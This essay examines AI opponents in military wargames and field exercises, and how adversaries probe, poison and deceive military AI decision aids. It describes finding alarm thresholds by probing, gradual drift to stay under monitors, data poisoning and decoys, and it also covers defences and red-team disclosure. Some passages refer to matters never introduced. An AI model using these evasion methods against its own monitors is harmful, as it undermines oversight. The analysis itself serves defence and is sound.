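The company Strategy Robot built the AI opponent. Its founder, Tuomas Sandholm, helped create Libratus, a program that beat four professional poker players in 2017. According to the Marine Corps announcement quoted in Harper (2026), *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, the opponent uses computational game theory, anticipates the player's actions and adjusts its strategy during the game. The organisers have not published tests of how well the AI plays.

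This changes AI's role at the university. NTSA's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023) reports that in 2023 the university's wargaming director, Tim Barrick, described AI as a partner for overloaded staffs. It might, for example, alert players that they were in range of three different weapon systems.

Mindgame's players may face the AI many times if enough software licences are available. They must complete at least five games in each scenario, and only their five best scores in each count. This rewards persistence as well as skill. Suppose a player never improves, and their scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds fall between 40 and 60. Their counted scores will average about 50 if they play only five games, but about 62 if they play 20. The final table will therefore be poor evidence of who learned most. However, the rule does let players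 experiment without a failed attempt lowering their final score.

### Why this opponent should be harder to exploit

A scripted opponent follows fixed rules, such as firing all its missiles when an enemy ship comes within 200 kilometres. A player who discovers that rule can exploit it in every game by sending one cheap ship within that distance, waiting until the missiles are gone and attacking with everything else.

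A game-theoretic program looks for strategies that remain effective even against the opponent's best response. If always firing at 200 kilometres lets a cheap ship empty the magazines, the program should account for that weakness before anyone plays. It might then fire at some approaching ships but not others, so the player can no longer rely on the trick. Its strategy should therefore be less exploitable than the script.

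Nobody outside the project can say how much lower. Even leading poker programs had large weaknesses, and Command has many more possible moves, because ships and aircraft can go almost anywhere at any time. The program presumably compares a limited number of plans, so a player might beat it with one it never considered. The promise that it adapts is also ambiguous. It could mean that the program makes a new plan when the situation changes, or that it learns a player's habits over several games. A player would have reason to fake a habit only in the second case.

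Beating the AI once would be very weak evidence of an officer's skill. In the reserve game, an attacker succeeds 44% of the time even against a perfect defender. At those odds, an officer has only about a 2% chance of winning eight of ten games by luck, but if 100 officers played ten games each, two or three would probably do it. The organisers should therefore ask anyone with a remarkable record to repeat it in new games.

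If the wins continue, there are several possible reasons for them:

| Why a player keeps winning | How the organisers could check |
|---|---|
| The scenario favours the player's side | Have the player and the AI swap sides |
| The AI misjudges a type of position | Have other players use the same method from different starting positions |
| The simulation makes a weapon or sensor too good | Have specialists correct the figures, then replay the games |
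| The player is a better tactician | Match the player against strong human opponents |

Players already swap sides in the Commandant's Cup, another Marine Corps University tournament. Each pair of players fights two games at once, and each player takes a different side in each game.

If nobody consistently beats the AI during Mindgame's four months, that will be weak evidence that it is sound. Go players, for example, had missed the Go program KataGo's weakness with rings of stones.

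### Sparring partner or target

Officers can use an AI opponent as a sparring partner to get better at fighting, or they can try to break it, in which case the useful product is a defeat that others can reproduce. Mindgame's announcement describes a sparring partner, but its scoring rule is better suited to trying to break the AI.

The two designs need different software and different rewards. Officers trying to break an AI need the same version for weeks, complete records and unlimited attempts. A sparring partner should change before its users memorise it. If an officer wins 30 games with one strange trick, developers learn something valuable, but the officer may learn almost nothing about naval warfare after the first few games.

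Training against an AI that is very hard to exploit may not expose an officer's predictable habits. In the reserve game, an officer who always defends the northern bridge does no worse on average against an attacker that plays its equilibrium mix, so she could train for a year without discovering that she is predictable. In larger games, an equilibrium opponent gains from blunders, such as leaving a tanker unprotected, but it does not search for its opponent's habits. Officers therefore also need human or software opponents that search for those habits.

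Officers also need to train against some opponents that imitate a particular enemy. A game-theoretic program picks moves that are strong under the simulation's payoffs, but a real navy has a doctrine, and an admiral may be more cautious than the payoffs justify.

In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) want AI opponents mainly for variety. Many training exercises have a scripted enemy, and officers who know the design of an exercise may learn how to pass it instead of how to fight an enemy who adapts. Experienced people can play a better enemy, but they are scarce and need a lot of preparation. Garinet and Murphy hope AI can give many more officers varied opponents, with instructors still in charge. This seems a sensible use for AI as long as the opponents really differ, because an officer who faces the same AI in every scenario could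 learn a lot about that AI and little else.

### Predict, play, explain, repeat

This proposed four-step training cycle aims to teach officers how to work out an unfamiliar AI's behaviour.

An officer plays the attacker at the river while an AI places the defender's reserve. Before each move, she writes down how likely she thinks the reserve is to be in the North, and why. Instructors can score these forecasts by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting North as 1 and South as 0. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the reserve is in the North and 0.81 if it is in the South. Lower scores are better, and someone who always writes 50% scores 0.25.

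This score penalizes officers who see patterns that aren't there. Against an AI that chooses North at random 60% of the time, the best forecast is 60% every night, which averages 0.24. An officer who believes the AI nearly always chooses North and forecasts 90% every night averages 0.33, which is worse than someone who knows nothing would score. Instructors should compare her score with the best one possible against that AI, because 0.24 could be a poor score against a more predictable opponent.

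She then plays the move. Acting on her forecast is important because forecasts of 55% and 95% may justify very different risks.

Afterwards, the officer explains her errors. For this, Mindgame gives players a language model that can discuss the data from their games and point out strengths and weaknesses. The US Naval War College experimented with AI tools for analysing Global 21, a nine-day wargame it ran with more than 700 participants. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that such tools can struggle to identify which player decisions mattered and to separate important developments from noise. Analysing Mindgame's data is easier in one respect, because it all comes from a single computer game, but the model could still give a fluent explanation that blames the wrong decision.

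Instructors can use a simulator to check a language model's explanation of a defeat. Suppose the explanation is that the officer lost because she sent her carrier east. The instructors can return to that moment, send the carrier west instead, and run both versions a few hundred times. If she wins 40% of the games in one version and 41% in the other, the decision hardly mattered.

Finally, the instructors alter the AI without telling her what they changed. For example, an AI that used to favour the North might now place the reserve according to the latest radio intercept. An officer who has only memorised "it goes north" will do badly, but one who has learned to test her theories should notice the change. The number of nights before her forecasts recover measures that skill. In some rounds the instructors should leave the AI unchanged, so that she doesn't learn to expect a change every time.

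### Measuring what officers learn

A rising score against one AI does not prove that an officer is improving at anything else, because she may have learned only the game's menus, the scenario or that AI's habits. Mindgame preferred experienced players, who had less to learn about the menus but could still learn the scenario and the AI's habits. The players also volunteered, so they probably differ from officers in general.

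A better test, also a proposal, would randomly assign officers to train for the same number of hours against an adaptive AI, a scripted opponent or other officers. They would all then play an unfamiliar opponent in a new scenario, preferably in different simulation software. Judges who did not know how each officer had trained would assess the decisions as well as the results, because a good decision can still lead to a loss. A repeat test six months later would show how much the officers had retained.

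Researchers would need almost 400 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the win rate from 50% to 60% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They would need more if each officer played several games, since one person's games are not independent. Computer simulations make that many games practical, as they do for override practice, but no army could repeat a brigade exercise 400 times.

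### Combined Resolve 26-07

Field exercises include real terrain, broken-down vehicles and tired crews. The best-known recent example is Combined Resolve 26-07, held at Hohenfels in Germany from 9 April to 10 May 2026 with more than 3,600 participants from seven nations (Corregidor, 2026, *Combined Resolve 26-07*). The main American unit was Greywolf, an armoured brigade. Drone crews from Ukraine's 412th Regiment, known as Nemesis, reinforced the training centre's opposing force.

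These drones had human operators, so the brigade was not fighting an AI opponent. The exercise is still relevant because vehicles have to hide from a drone's camera whether a person or a program examines the picture.

Volný's *Nemesis proti Greywolf* summarises an account that the brigade's commander, Colonel Michael Ziegelhofer, and six of his officers published in Military Review. The opposing force made contact with drones more than 750 times. Drones, directly or by guiding artillery, caused about 70% of the brigade's simulated casualties in the first three days, and their share fell below 30% by the end of the third day. El Español's *Operadores ucranianos de drones asombran al US Army en un ejercicio* (2026) places the fall after those three days.

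The date matters because the Ukrainians switched sides partway through the exercise. Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of the brigade's companies, writes in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened* that they worked alongside the Americans in the second half. If the share had already fallen by the third day, the brigade achieved this while Nemesis was still hunting it. If it fell later, some of the improvement may have come from Nemesis no longer hunting the brigade.

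The percentages are also shares of all casualties, so they can fall even if drones do just as much damage. If drones caused 70 of 100 casualties on one day and 70 of 240 on another, their share would drop from 70% to 29%. The brigade's officers were also assessing their own unit. Their figures are reasonable evidence that the brigade adapted, but they do not measure how much safer it became.

Jammers protected areas up to 2 kilometres wide but had to stay in place, which left moving units exposed, and they were practically useless against drones guided through a fibre-optic cable. The brigade relied instead on camouflage, dispersal, speed and less obvious routes. Watson's company hid its vehicles under heavy trees and drove through steep gullies because it expected Nemesis to be watching the roads. Crews also switched off the system that showed where friendly units were, limited radio traffic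 and disconnected satellite links. These measures made the brigade harder to command, and resupply took twice as long as planned.

Towards the end, the brigade broke through dense forest in two places about 6 kilometres apart. The officers write that the enemy could not tell which was the main attack and stopped neither. This is the reserve game played on real ground, and if the officers are right, the deception here affected what the enemy did as well as what it believed. But by then Nemesis was apparently helping the Americans, and the enemy had lost its reserves before the attack, so it might have failed to stop the brigade even if it had known the plan.

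Simplified rules also affected the losses. Observers recorded a kill if a drone merely hovered over a vehicle or came within a set distance of it, according to Fakty's *Дроны против бронетехники* (2026). In war, some of those drones would miss or fail to explode. Organisers also returned destroyed vehicles to the exercise as fresh units, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game*, so one vehicle could be counted as a loss more than once.

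Digi24's *5 lucruri de știut după exercițiul militar*, citing the Kyiv Post, describes two other exercises in which small Ukrainian crews did similar damage. In Estonia in 2025, about ten operators knocked out at least 17 vehicles. In one scenario on the Swedish island of Gotland in 2026, Ukrainians "destroyed" 28 of 32 vehicles. These crews had years of combat experience, which may explain much of their success.

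### Deception practice for small units

Shaw argued in 2026 for training small units in deception. Small units are a practical place to start because drones film individual vehicles and soldiers, and one careless platoon can expose a brigade's false position. Watson's soldiers began to study what they looked like from above, and any company with a cheap drone can do the same. One platoon could set up a real and a fake position, and another could search for both from the air and explain which one it thinks is real.

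At Saber Junction, another US Army exercise in Germany, the opposing force used inflatable vehicles to distract the 173rd Airborne Brigade's reconnaissance drones, according to DroneXL (2026). Such exercises could also test AI if the opposing force had its own decision aid. Organisers would have to record the aid's output, the opposing commander's decision and the outcome separately, and run some attacks without decoys for comparison.

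This is also a proposal, and it requires giving the opposing force good software, because officers who train against a crude aid will learn to beat crude aids. China's army also has a standing opposing force at its Zhurihe training base.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

An opposing force can teach officers something only if the organisers let it win. In summer 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined live troops with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side, Blue, could not intercept them. Red struck first with cruise missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships in the simulation.

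The controllers refloated the ships and carried on. They later told Red to expose its air defences and not to fire on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander in protest during the exercise, and Blue won. The military later acknowledged in a report that the restrictions on Red had eventually become tight enough to predetermine the result.

Refloating the fleet was justified because thousands of troops had come to train and would have learned little from going home early. The organisers of Combined Resolve revived vehicles for the same reason. Reviving a force does not harm the evidence if the organisers record how it was destroyed and then let the enemy try again. The restrictions on Red were much worse, because they kept the exercise from testing whether Blue could cope with a commander who behaved unexpectedly.

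Organisers might likewise ban an officer's method of beating an AI as an abuse of the software, and sometimes they would be right. Before banning it, they should record it, ask specialists whether it could work in war, and play some games in which it remains legal. Van Riper's victory shows why the specialists are necessary. Defenders of the exercise have argued that the simulation did not represent the ships' defences properly. If so, Red may have beaten the simulation more thoroughly than it could have beaten the fleet.

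### False lessons

The most serious objection to these games is that players learn the quirks of a simulator and then rely on them in war. An AI opponent can make this worse because its strategy comes from the same simulator.

Suppose, for example, that a ship's defences in the simulation can stop 20 missiles at once. An officer who fires 24 gets four through and wins every time. If the real defences can stop 25, the same attack achieves nothing. Instructors can look for this problem by replaying the attack with different figures. If it wins whether the defences stop 15 missiles or 30, it probably does not depend on that number. If it stops working at 24, the officer has learned that her plan depends on a figure she needs to check with the intelligence staff.

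A high win rate in a simulator can also make a plan look better than an ordinary one when it is not. Suppose a trick wins 90% of simulated games, but there is only a 50% chance that the simulation is right about the feature the trick depends on. If the simulation is wrong, the trick works 20% of the time. Its overall chance of success is 55%, so a conventional attack with a 60% chance would be better. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat tournament scores as proof that an officer is ready for war. It is a weaker reason to reject exercises that teach her to form and test a theory about an opponent, provided that instructors keep changing the opponent and the simulator.

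Live exercises have the same problem because they have their own quirks. Watson's company had to enter the training area through its only gate while Nemesis watched from above. Watson also concluded that human operators were a weak point, because the drones disappeared when the Americans went after the people flying them. That lesson held against Nemesis but may not hold against drones that can find their targets without an operator nearby.

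## How an adversary learns a force's patterns and how to deny them

Officers in a tournament can play the same AI opponent dozens of times, but an enemy commander can't test the brigade's decision aid that way and has to learn about it from outside.

### Five ways to learn how an aid behaves

An adversary that watches a force's operations and exercises can see what it did, but not the advice behind it. Watching has become much easier. Three days before the United States and Israel struck Iran in February 2026, the Chinese firm MizarVision began publishing AI-labelled images of American deployments in the Middle East. By 1 March it had recorded about 2,500 American assets, according to 謝. Any government can buy satellite pictures, but labels would let a rival search months of them for habits, such as which aircraft move before a strike. Countries may also share what they observe. New America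 describes Russia sharing wartime lessons with China, Iran and North Korea, and infers that these almost certainly cover deception.

An outsider can also probe by doing something and observing the reaction. In a 2020 essay in The Forge, Jacob Simpson imagines an enemy warning system that counts Australian transport flights and treats a sudden rise as preparation for an attack. Suppose the alarm threshold is somewhere between 1 and 32 flights a day, and the enemy visibly switches on its radars when the alarm goes off. Flying 16 flights shows which half of the range contains the threshold, and halving the range each day finds the exact number in five days. A real enemy may react late or for other reasons, and may notice the probing and change the threshold. Maurin's fake radio call at Pokrovsk successfully probed people, and the attack on KataGo depended on being able to test positions on the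 program at will. There appears to be no public case of a force finding the threshold of an enemy's decision aid.

An adversary can learn what a force intends to do from its doctrine and what it wants to buy from its contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Some were quite specific, such as one for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. But public documents can also mislead readers. An older CSET study found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections.

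An adversary can consult a similar model to see what a force's AI aid would probably recommend, if it can guess the aid's inputs. Officers in Morocco questioned Maven through Claude, a language model anyone can pay to use, but paying for it does not give an adversary the military's data or instructions. No force is publicly known to have predicted an enemy aid's recommendations this way. Iran has reportedly used commercial models for a different purpose, to find and target American bases, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*.

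An enemy would learn the most by stealing the decision aid. With a copy of the aid, its instructions and its data, the enemy could run it as often as they liked, much as the KataGo researchers did, until an update made the copy obsolete. There seems to be no public record of anyone stealing a military decision aid. Drones that recognise targets by themselves carry their software into enemy territory, so capturing one may be easier than hacking it.

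### What an enemy can do with a threshold

An enemy who knows the threshold for a warning can stay just below it. Simpson also suggests slowly changing what the system classes as normal, an idea borrowed from hackers who increase their activity in a network so gradually that its defences adjust to it.

Suppose a warning system compares each day's flights with the average of the previous ten days and raises an alarm if they are more than 20% higher. An air force that flies 100 times a day and doubles that overnight will trigger the alarm. If it adds 2% a day instead, it will reach 200 flights after 35 days, and no day will be more than about 11% above the recent average. The defender can catch this by also comparing each day with the same month of the previous year, but will then get false alarms whenever the other side's routine changes for innocent reasons.

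Simpson expects an AI aid to be weakest at the start of a war, because its developers had to train it largely on simulated battles that reflect their own beliefs about the enemy. Simpson also claims that a single successful deception might permanently destroy an enemy's trust in its AI, but gives no example, and armies have often kept using intelligence sources that misled them once.

### China's plan for attacking military AI

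In May 2025, PLA Daily argued that the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack its data, its algorithms and its computing power at the same time. Defense One describes what this involves:

- Data: coatings and emitters make a vehicle look like a different one to radar and thermal cameras, and false or corrupted examples enter the enemy's data.
- Algorithms: specially designed inputs exploit a model's weak spots or send it on fruitless searches.
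- Computing power: missiles or hackers destroy data centres and the links to them, or electronic noise keeps them busy.

The newspaper had been developing these ideas for years. In February 2020, PLA Daily (2020) named data, computing power and algorithms as strengths that China should build for its joint operations. That May, PLA Daily (2020) warned that AI remains vulnerable to poisoned data, and remarked that breaking into a potential enemy's systems is normal in war. The warning about poisoned data also applies to China's own AI.

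According to PLA Daily (2021), when the Allies were preparing the Normandy landings, they sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and they kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. The April 2021 article predicted that such deception would spread from people to machines. An aid that only counted flights would have favoured Calais by two to one. But deceivers also have to worry about being predictable, because an analyst who discovered the fixed ratio could have used it to work out the real landing area.

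*The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022), a Chinese paper, proposes using adversarial inputs to delay an opponent's kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. RAND's tests with the Jeep suggest that this would be difficult to do with printed patterns against a high-flying drone.

Attacking all three parts at once may also be less effective than PLA Daily expects. The staff will notice if the brigade loses its link to the data centre, and will go back to paper maps, but they may not notice if the enemy's decoys mislead the labelling software. An enemy who uses both jamming and decoys may cut the link that would have carried the false picture to the brigade. Jamming makes sense for an enemy who wants to slow the headquarters down, but it can ruin a plan to trick the headquarters into sending its reserve north.

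The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study made with the office of NATO's chief scientist, uses the same three categories and examines how an enemy could attack each one by cyber, physical or electromagnetic means. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' training data. In Taiwan's naval journal, 張志威 (2026) warns that Chinese AI wargaming could predict the navy's unconventional tactics and infer missing information well enough to find Taiwan's hidden forces. He recommends countering it with polluted data and tactical lures. If Chinese software does infer missing information, a few planted clues might be enough to mislead it, but his warning is not evidence that it can make such inferences reliably.

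### The trap at Zhurihe

Chinese troops seem to have used these ideas successfully in one exercise at the Zhurihe training base in the Gobi Desert. The Blue force, which plays the enemy, fired on the Red force's artillery at night and appeared to destroy it. As Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its firing units.

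The Red commander said afterwards that he had set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of troops and units. According to Defense One, these misled Blue's sensors and its AI-assisted targeting, and Blue's guns gave away their positions by firing. *Leveraging Multi-Domain Military Deception to Expose the Enemy in 2035* (Pikner, 2021) proposed this kind of trap for the US Army.

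The story comes from Chinese military sources, and the explanation comes from the officer who thought of the deception. If the story is accurate, the decoys misled Blue's targeting, Blue chose to fire at them, and it lost much of its artillery as a result. But the published account doesn't give the date, the number of decoys or the result of a similar night without them. It also doesn't separate the software's mistakes from those of Blue's officers, who might have fired at the same decoys without any AI. Artillery also gives away its position when it fires at real targets, but the decoys made Blue waste its first strike, so Red's real guns survived to shoot back.

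The exercise is therefore reasonable evidence that Chinese units practise this kind of deception, but weak evidence of how well it works against AI. Chinese units also practise spotting decoys. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills so that its pilots had to tell them apart.

### Wish lists and working systems

Chinese companies sell much of the equipment the doctrine calls for. Defense One found one company offering inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and others selling camouflage meant to hide from several sensors at once or devices that generate false radar targets. The catalogues don't show whether the PLA has bought these products or whether they fool modern sensors.

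The procurement requests are better evidence because the PLA was looking for someone to do the work, but they still describe things it did not yet have. Most requests had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months, which suggests prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, but their data leaves out classified contracts, so the PLA may have more advanced projects.

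A lack of training data may hold some of these projects back. China has fought no recent war, and its developers lack classified pictures and the radar and electronic signatures of many foreign weapons, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. An aid that fills these gaps with public sources is easier for outsiders to mislead. The same researchers warn that armed forces may flood social media with false signals or disrupt commercial satellite companies to deceive each other's AI, which could accidentally escalate a crisis.

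### False reports inside China's army

China's own officers may be corrupting their military's data. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that purges by Xi Jinping, China's leader, have made honest reporting dangerous. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* describes a database of more than 100 senior officers purged or possibly purged since 2022. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready for war even if it isn't. If a planning aid learns from such reports, it will reproduce the exaggerations for leaders who bought it because they distrusted their officers.

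Suppose that 60 of an army's 100 battalions are ready and always report that they are. If half of the other 40 also claim to be ready, the aid counts 80 ready battalions, and a report of readiness is true 75% of the time. If fear leads 36 of the 40 to claim they are ready, the aid counts 96, and a report is true only 62.5% of the time. Since 60% of all the battalions are ready anyway, the reports then hardly help to identify which ones are.

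Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 340 link AI to training data or its quality, and the newspaper mentioned fabricated data 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. But Lim found no article that connects pressure to please superiors with the data military AI depends on. The leadership does know about the false reporting, since disciplinary rules it issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results".

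A keyword search can miss an argument made in unusual words, and Lim points out that such criticism may be absent only because nobody can publish it in the military's own newspaper. The study shows that officers have a motive to exaggerate, but it does not measure how wrong any Chinese system is. Exaggeration mainly affects planning aids that use human reports, such as readiness or supply figures, and has much less effect on software that finds ships or tanks in sensor data. An enemy could therefore expect Chinese planning aids to overrate Chinese units, but this would not help it hide a ship from detection software.

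PLA Daily usually responds to doubts about AI by pointing to the human commander. On 3 December 2026, it again called human wisdom irreplaceable in wartime decisions, because people understand complex situations and bear the final responsibility. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 saying commanders should have the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. Yet the purges have removed five of the six men Xi appointed to the top military commission in 2022, including the last two with much operational experience.

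### Are rigid command systems easier to fool?

Several writers think that political control makes the PLA easier to deceive or disrupt. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) describes subordinates who filter intelligence to suit their leaders, much as Lim does. Small Wars Journal focuses more on speed, arguing that political rigidity poorly suits weapons that depend on a constant flow of data from distant sensors.

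A rigid headquarters may be easier to mislead because its leader's expectations are well known and nobody dares to contradict them. But a deceiver usually needs the enemy to act, and a headquarters that waits for permission may act too late to fall into a trap. Blue's gunners at Zhurihe, for example, lost their guns because they fired promptly. A rigid headquarters is therefore probably easier to deceive about something that develops slowly, such as where an invasion will come, than to bait into acting within minutes.

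Open systems also fail. Hannibal fooled the Romans at Cannae, the main example in Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, although they served a republic with elected commanders. The American analyst who noticed changes at the school in Minab could apparently record them without fear, but the remark never reached the targeting database. The claim remains plausible, but nobody seems to have tested rigid and flexible headquarters against the same deception.

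### Making an aid harder to predict

A force cannot stop an enemy from watching, but it can make what the enemy learns less useful. One way is for the aid to choose at random among plans that are nearly as good as each other. Suppose it gives four plans a 62%, 61%, 60% and 45% chance of success, and an enemy who has prepared for the right plan cuts its chance by 15 percentage points. The enemy knows which plans are in the draw and prepares for one of them:

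| The aid chooses from | Success if the enemy has not prepared | Success if the enemy has prepared for one plan |
|---|---|---|
| The best plan only | 62% | 47% |
| The three best plans | 61% | 56% |
| All four plans | 57% | 53% |

Drawing at random from the best three plans loses one point against an enemy who isn't studying the force's patterns and gains nine against one who is. Adding the fourth plan, which is poor, makes the result worse. The main drawback is harder coordination, because engineers and supply units have to prepare for three plans until the draw, and neighbouring brigades learn late which one to support. Commanders may also lose trust in an aid that recommends the plan it ranked third, and testers have to check three plans and the draw.

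Giving brigades different models limits the damage when an enemy learns to exploit one. Judging by the KataGo attacks, this protects better against a trained program than against a person like Pelrine, who can adapt a trick. Different models also protect less if developers trained them all on the same data. The amount of testing rises with the number of models, so if one needs 300 clean trials, three need 900. If two brigades send their division different labels for the same vehicle, the division has to find out which is right. That takes time but may expose a deception.

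Staff can find some errors by tracing where data came from. *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) repeats the familiar point that military AI is only as good as its inputs. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had combined intercepted signals with public information. If every entry on the screen shows its source, date and last editor, analysts can see which part of a conclusion rests on a website anyone could have edited.

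A complete record of this kind does not make the data true. The brigade's drone did film eight tank-shaped objects in the northern wood, and an accurate record would confirm only that. In an army that punishes bad news, attaching names to reports might even encourage more false ones. Keeping the records also takes staff time, and a headquarters that ignores anything without a full history may miss an urgent warning from a new source.

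Limiting disclosure is an older defence, and China relies on it heavily. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) describes new rules that tighten control over military content on the Chinese internet. The procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, but the researchers already had copies. The PLA had published the requests to reach companies that had never worked with it, and an army that hides its needs will hear from fewer suppliers. Outside experts also cannot point out faults in systems they know nothing about.

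A force can also leave its real activity visible and surround it with fakes. RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal point out that a force trying to hide has complete data about itself, while its enemy must work from noisy and possibly false data. They suggest adding artificial signals to real radio traffic so the enemy never collects clean training examples. The force must then ensure that its own aids and its allies ignore the artificial signals, and a list of those signals would be valuable to an enemy who stole it.

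The remaining defence is to change the aid's behaviour once an enemy has learned it, but it is hard to tell when that has happened. According to the Atlantic Council, interference becomes difficult to distinguish from ordinary failure as AI systems become more complex. Changing the rules on a schedule avoids this problem. If the rule changes every 30 nights, an enemy that needs about 28 nights to recognise a habit of choosing North 80% of the time has only about two nights to exploit it. However, if the aid only alternates between two rules, the enemy will eventually learn both. An update may also leave the underlying weakness in place, as several of KataGo's updates did.

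Frequent changes burden the force. It has to test each new version again, and commanders have to relearn when to distrust the aid. The force should therefore limit scheduled changes to the choices that an enemy wants to forecast.

### Who should hear about a fault

A red team that finds a fault in an AI aid has to decide whom to tell, because publishing the fault helps people repair the aid but also helps an enemy attack it. The KataGo research helped with both repair and attack. Testing tools raise the same problem. The Chinese company RealAI sells software that automatically builds inputs to fool a model, and Defense One notes that people can also learn how to attack from tools marketed for defence.

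The better choice depends on how soon the enemy would find the fault by itself and how much publication speeds up the repair. Suppose a repair takes 12 months if the finding stays with the red team and the aid's maker gets to it only at the next major update. It takes three months if the red team publishes, or if it privately convinces the maker to act at once. The table gives the expected number of months in which the enemy knows about the fault before the repair, counting the month of discovery:

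| Enemy's monthly chance of finding the fault | Kept secret, slow repair | Published | Told privately, fast repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 3 | 0.6 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why telling the maker privately is usually best when one organisation controls the aid. Private warnings work less well for an open model that many armed forces and companies have downloaded, because nobody has a list of whom to tell. They also fail if the maker ignores them, and a red team may then have to threaten to publish to get a repair.

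Some faults, like KataGo's weakness with rings, have no complete fix yet. Publishing the details of such a fault gives the enemy a lasting advantage but helps the people fixing it only temporarily. A red team could instead publish its methods, the effort it spent and the general kind of failure, and withhold the exact inputs. Outsiders would then have to trust the result without being able to check it.

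Secrecy can also keep a warning from the officers who need it. The brigade commander needs to know that her aid's tank labels are unreliable at dusk, but not how an attack works, so the force could give its commanders the warning and withhold the reason. Even then, the weakness may leak, because an enemy who sees every brigade stop using the aid at dusk can work out when to attack.
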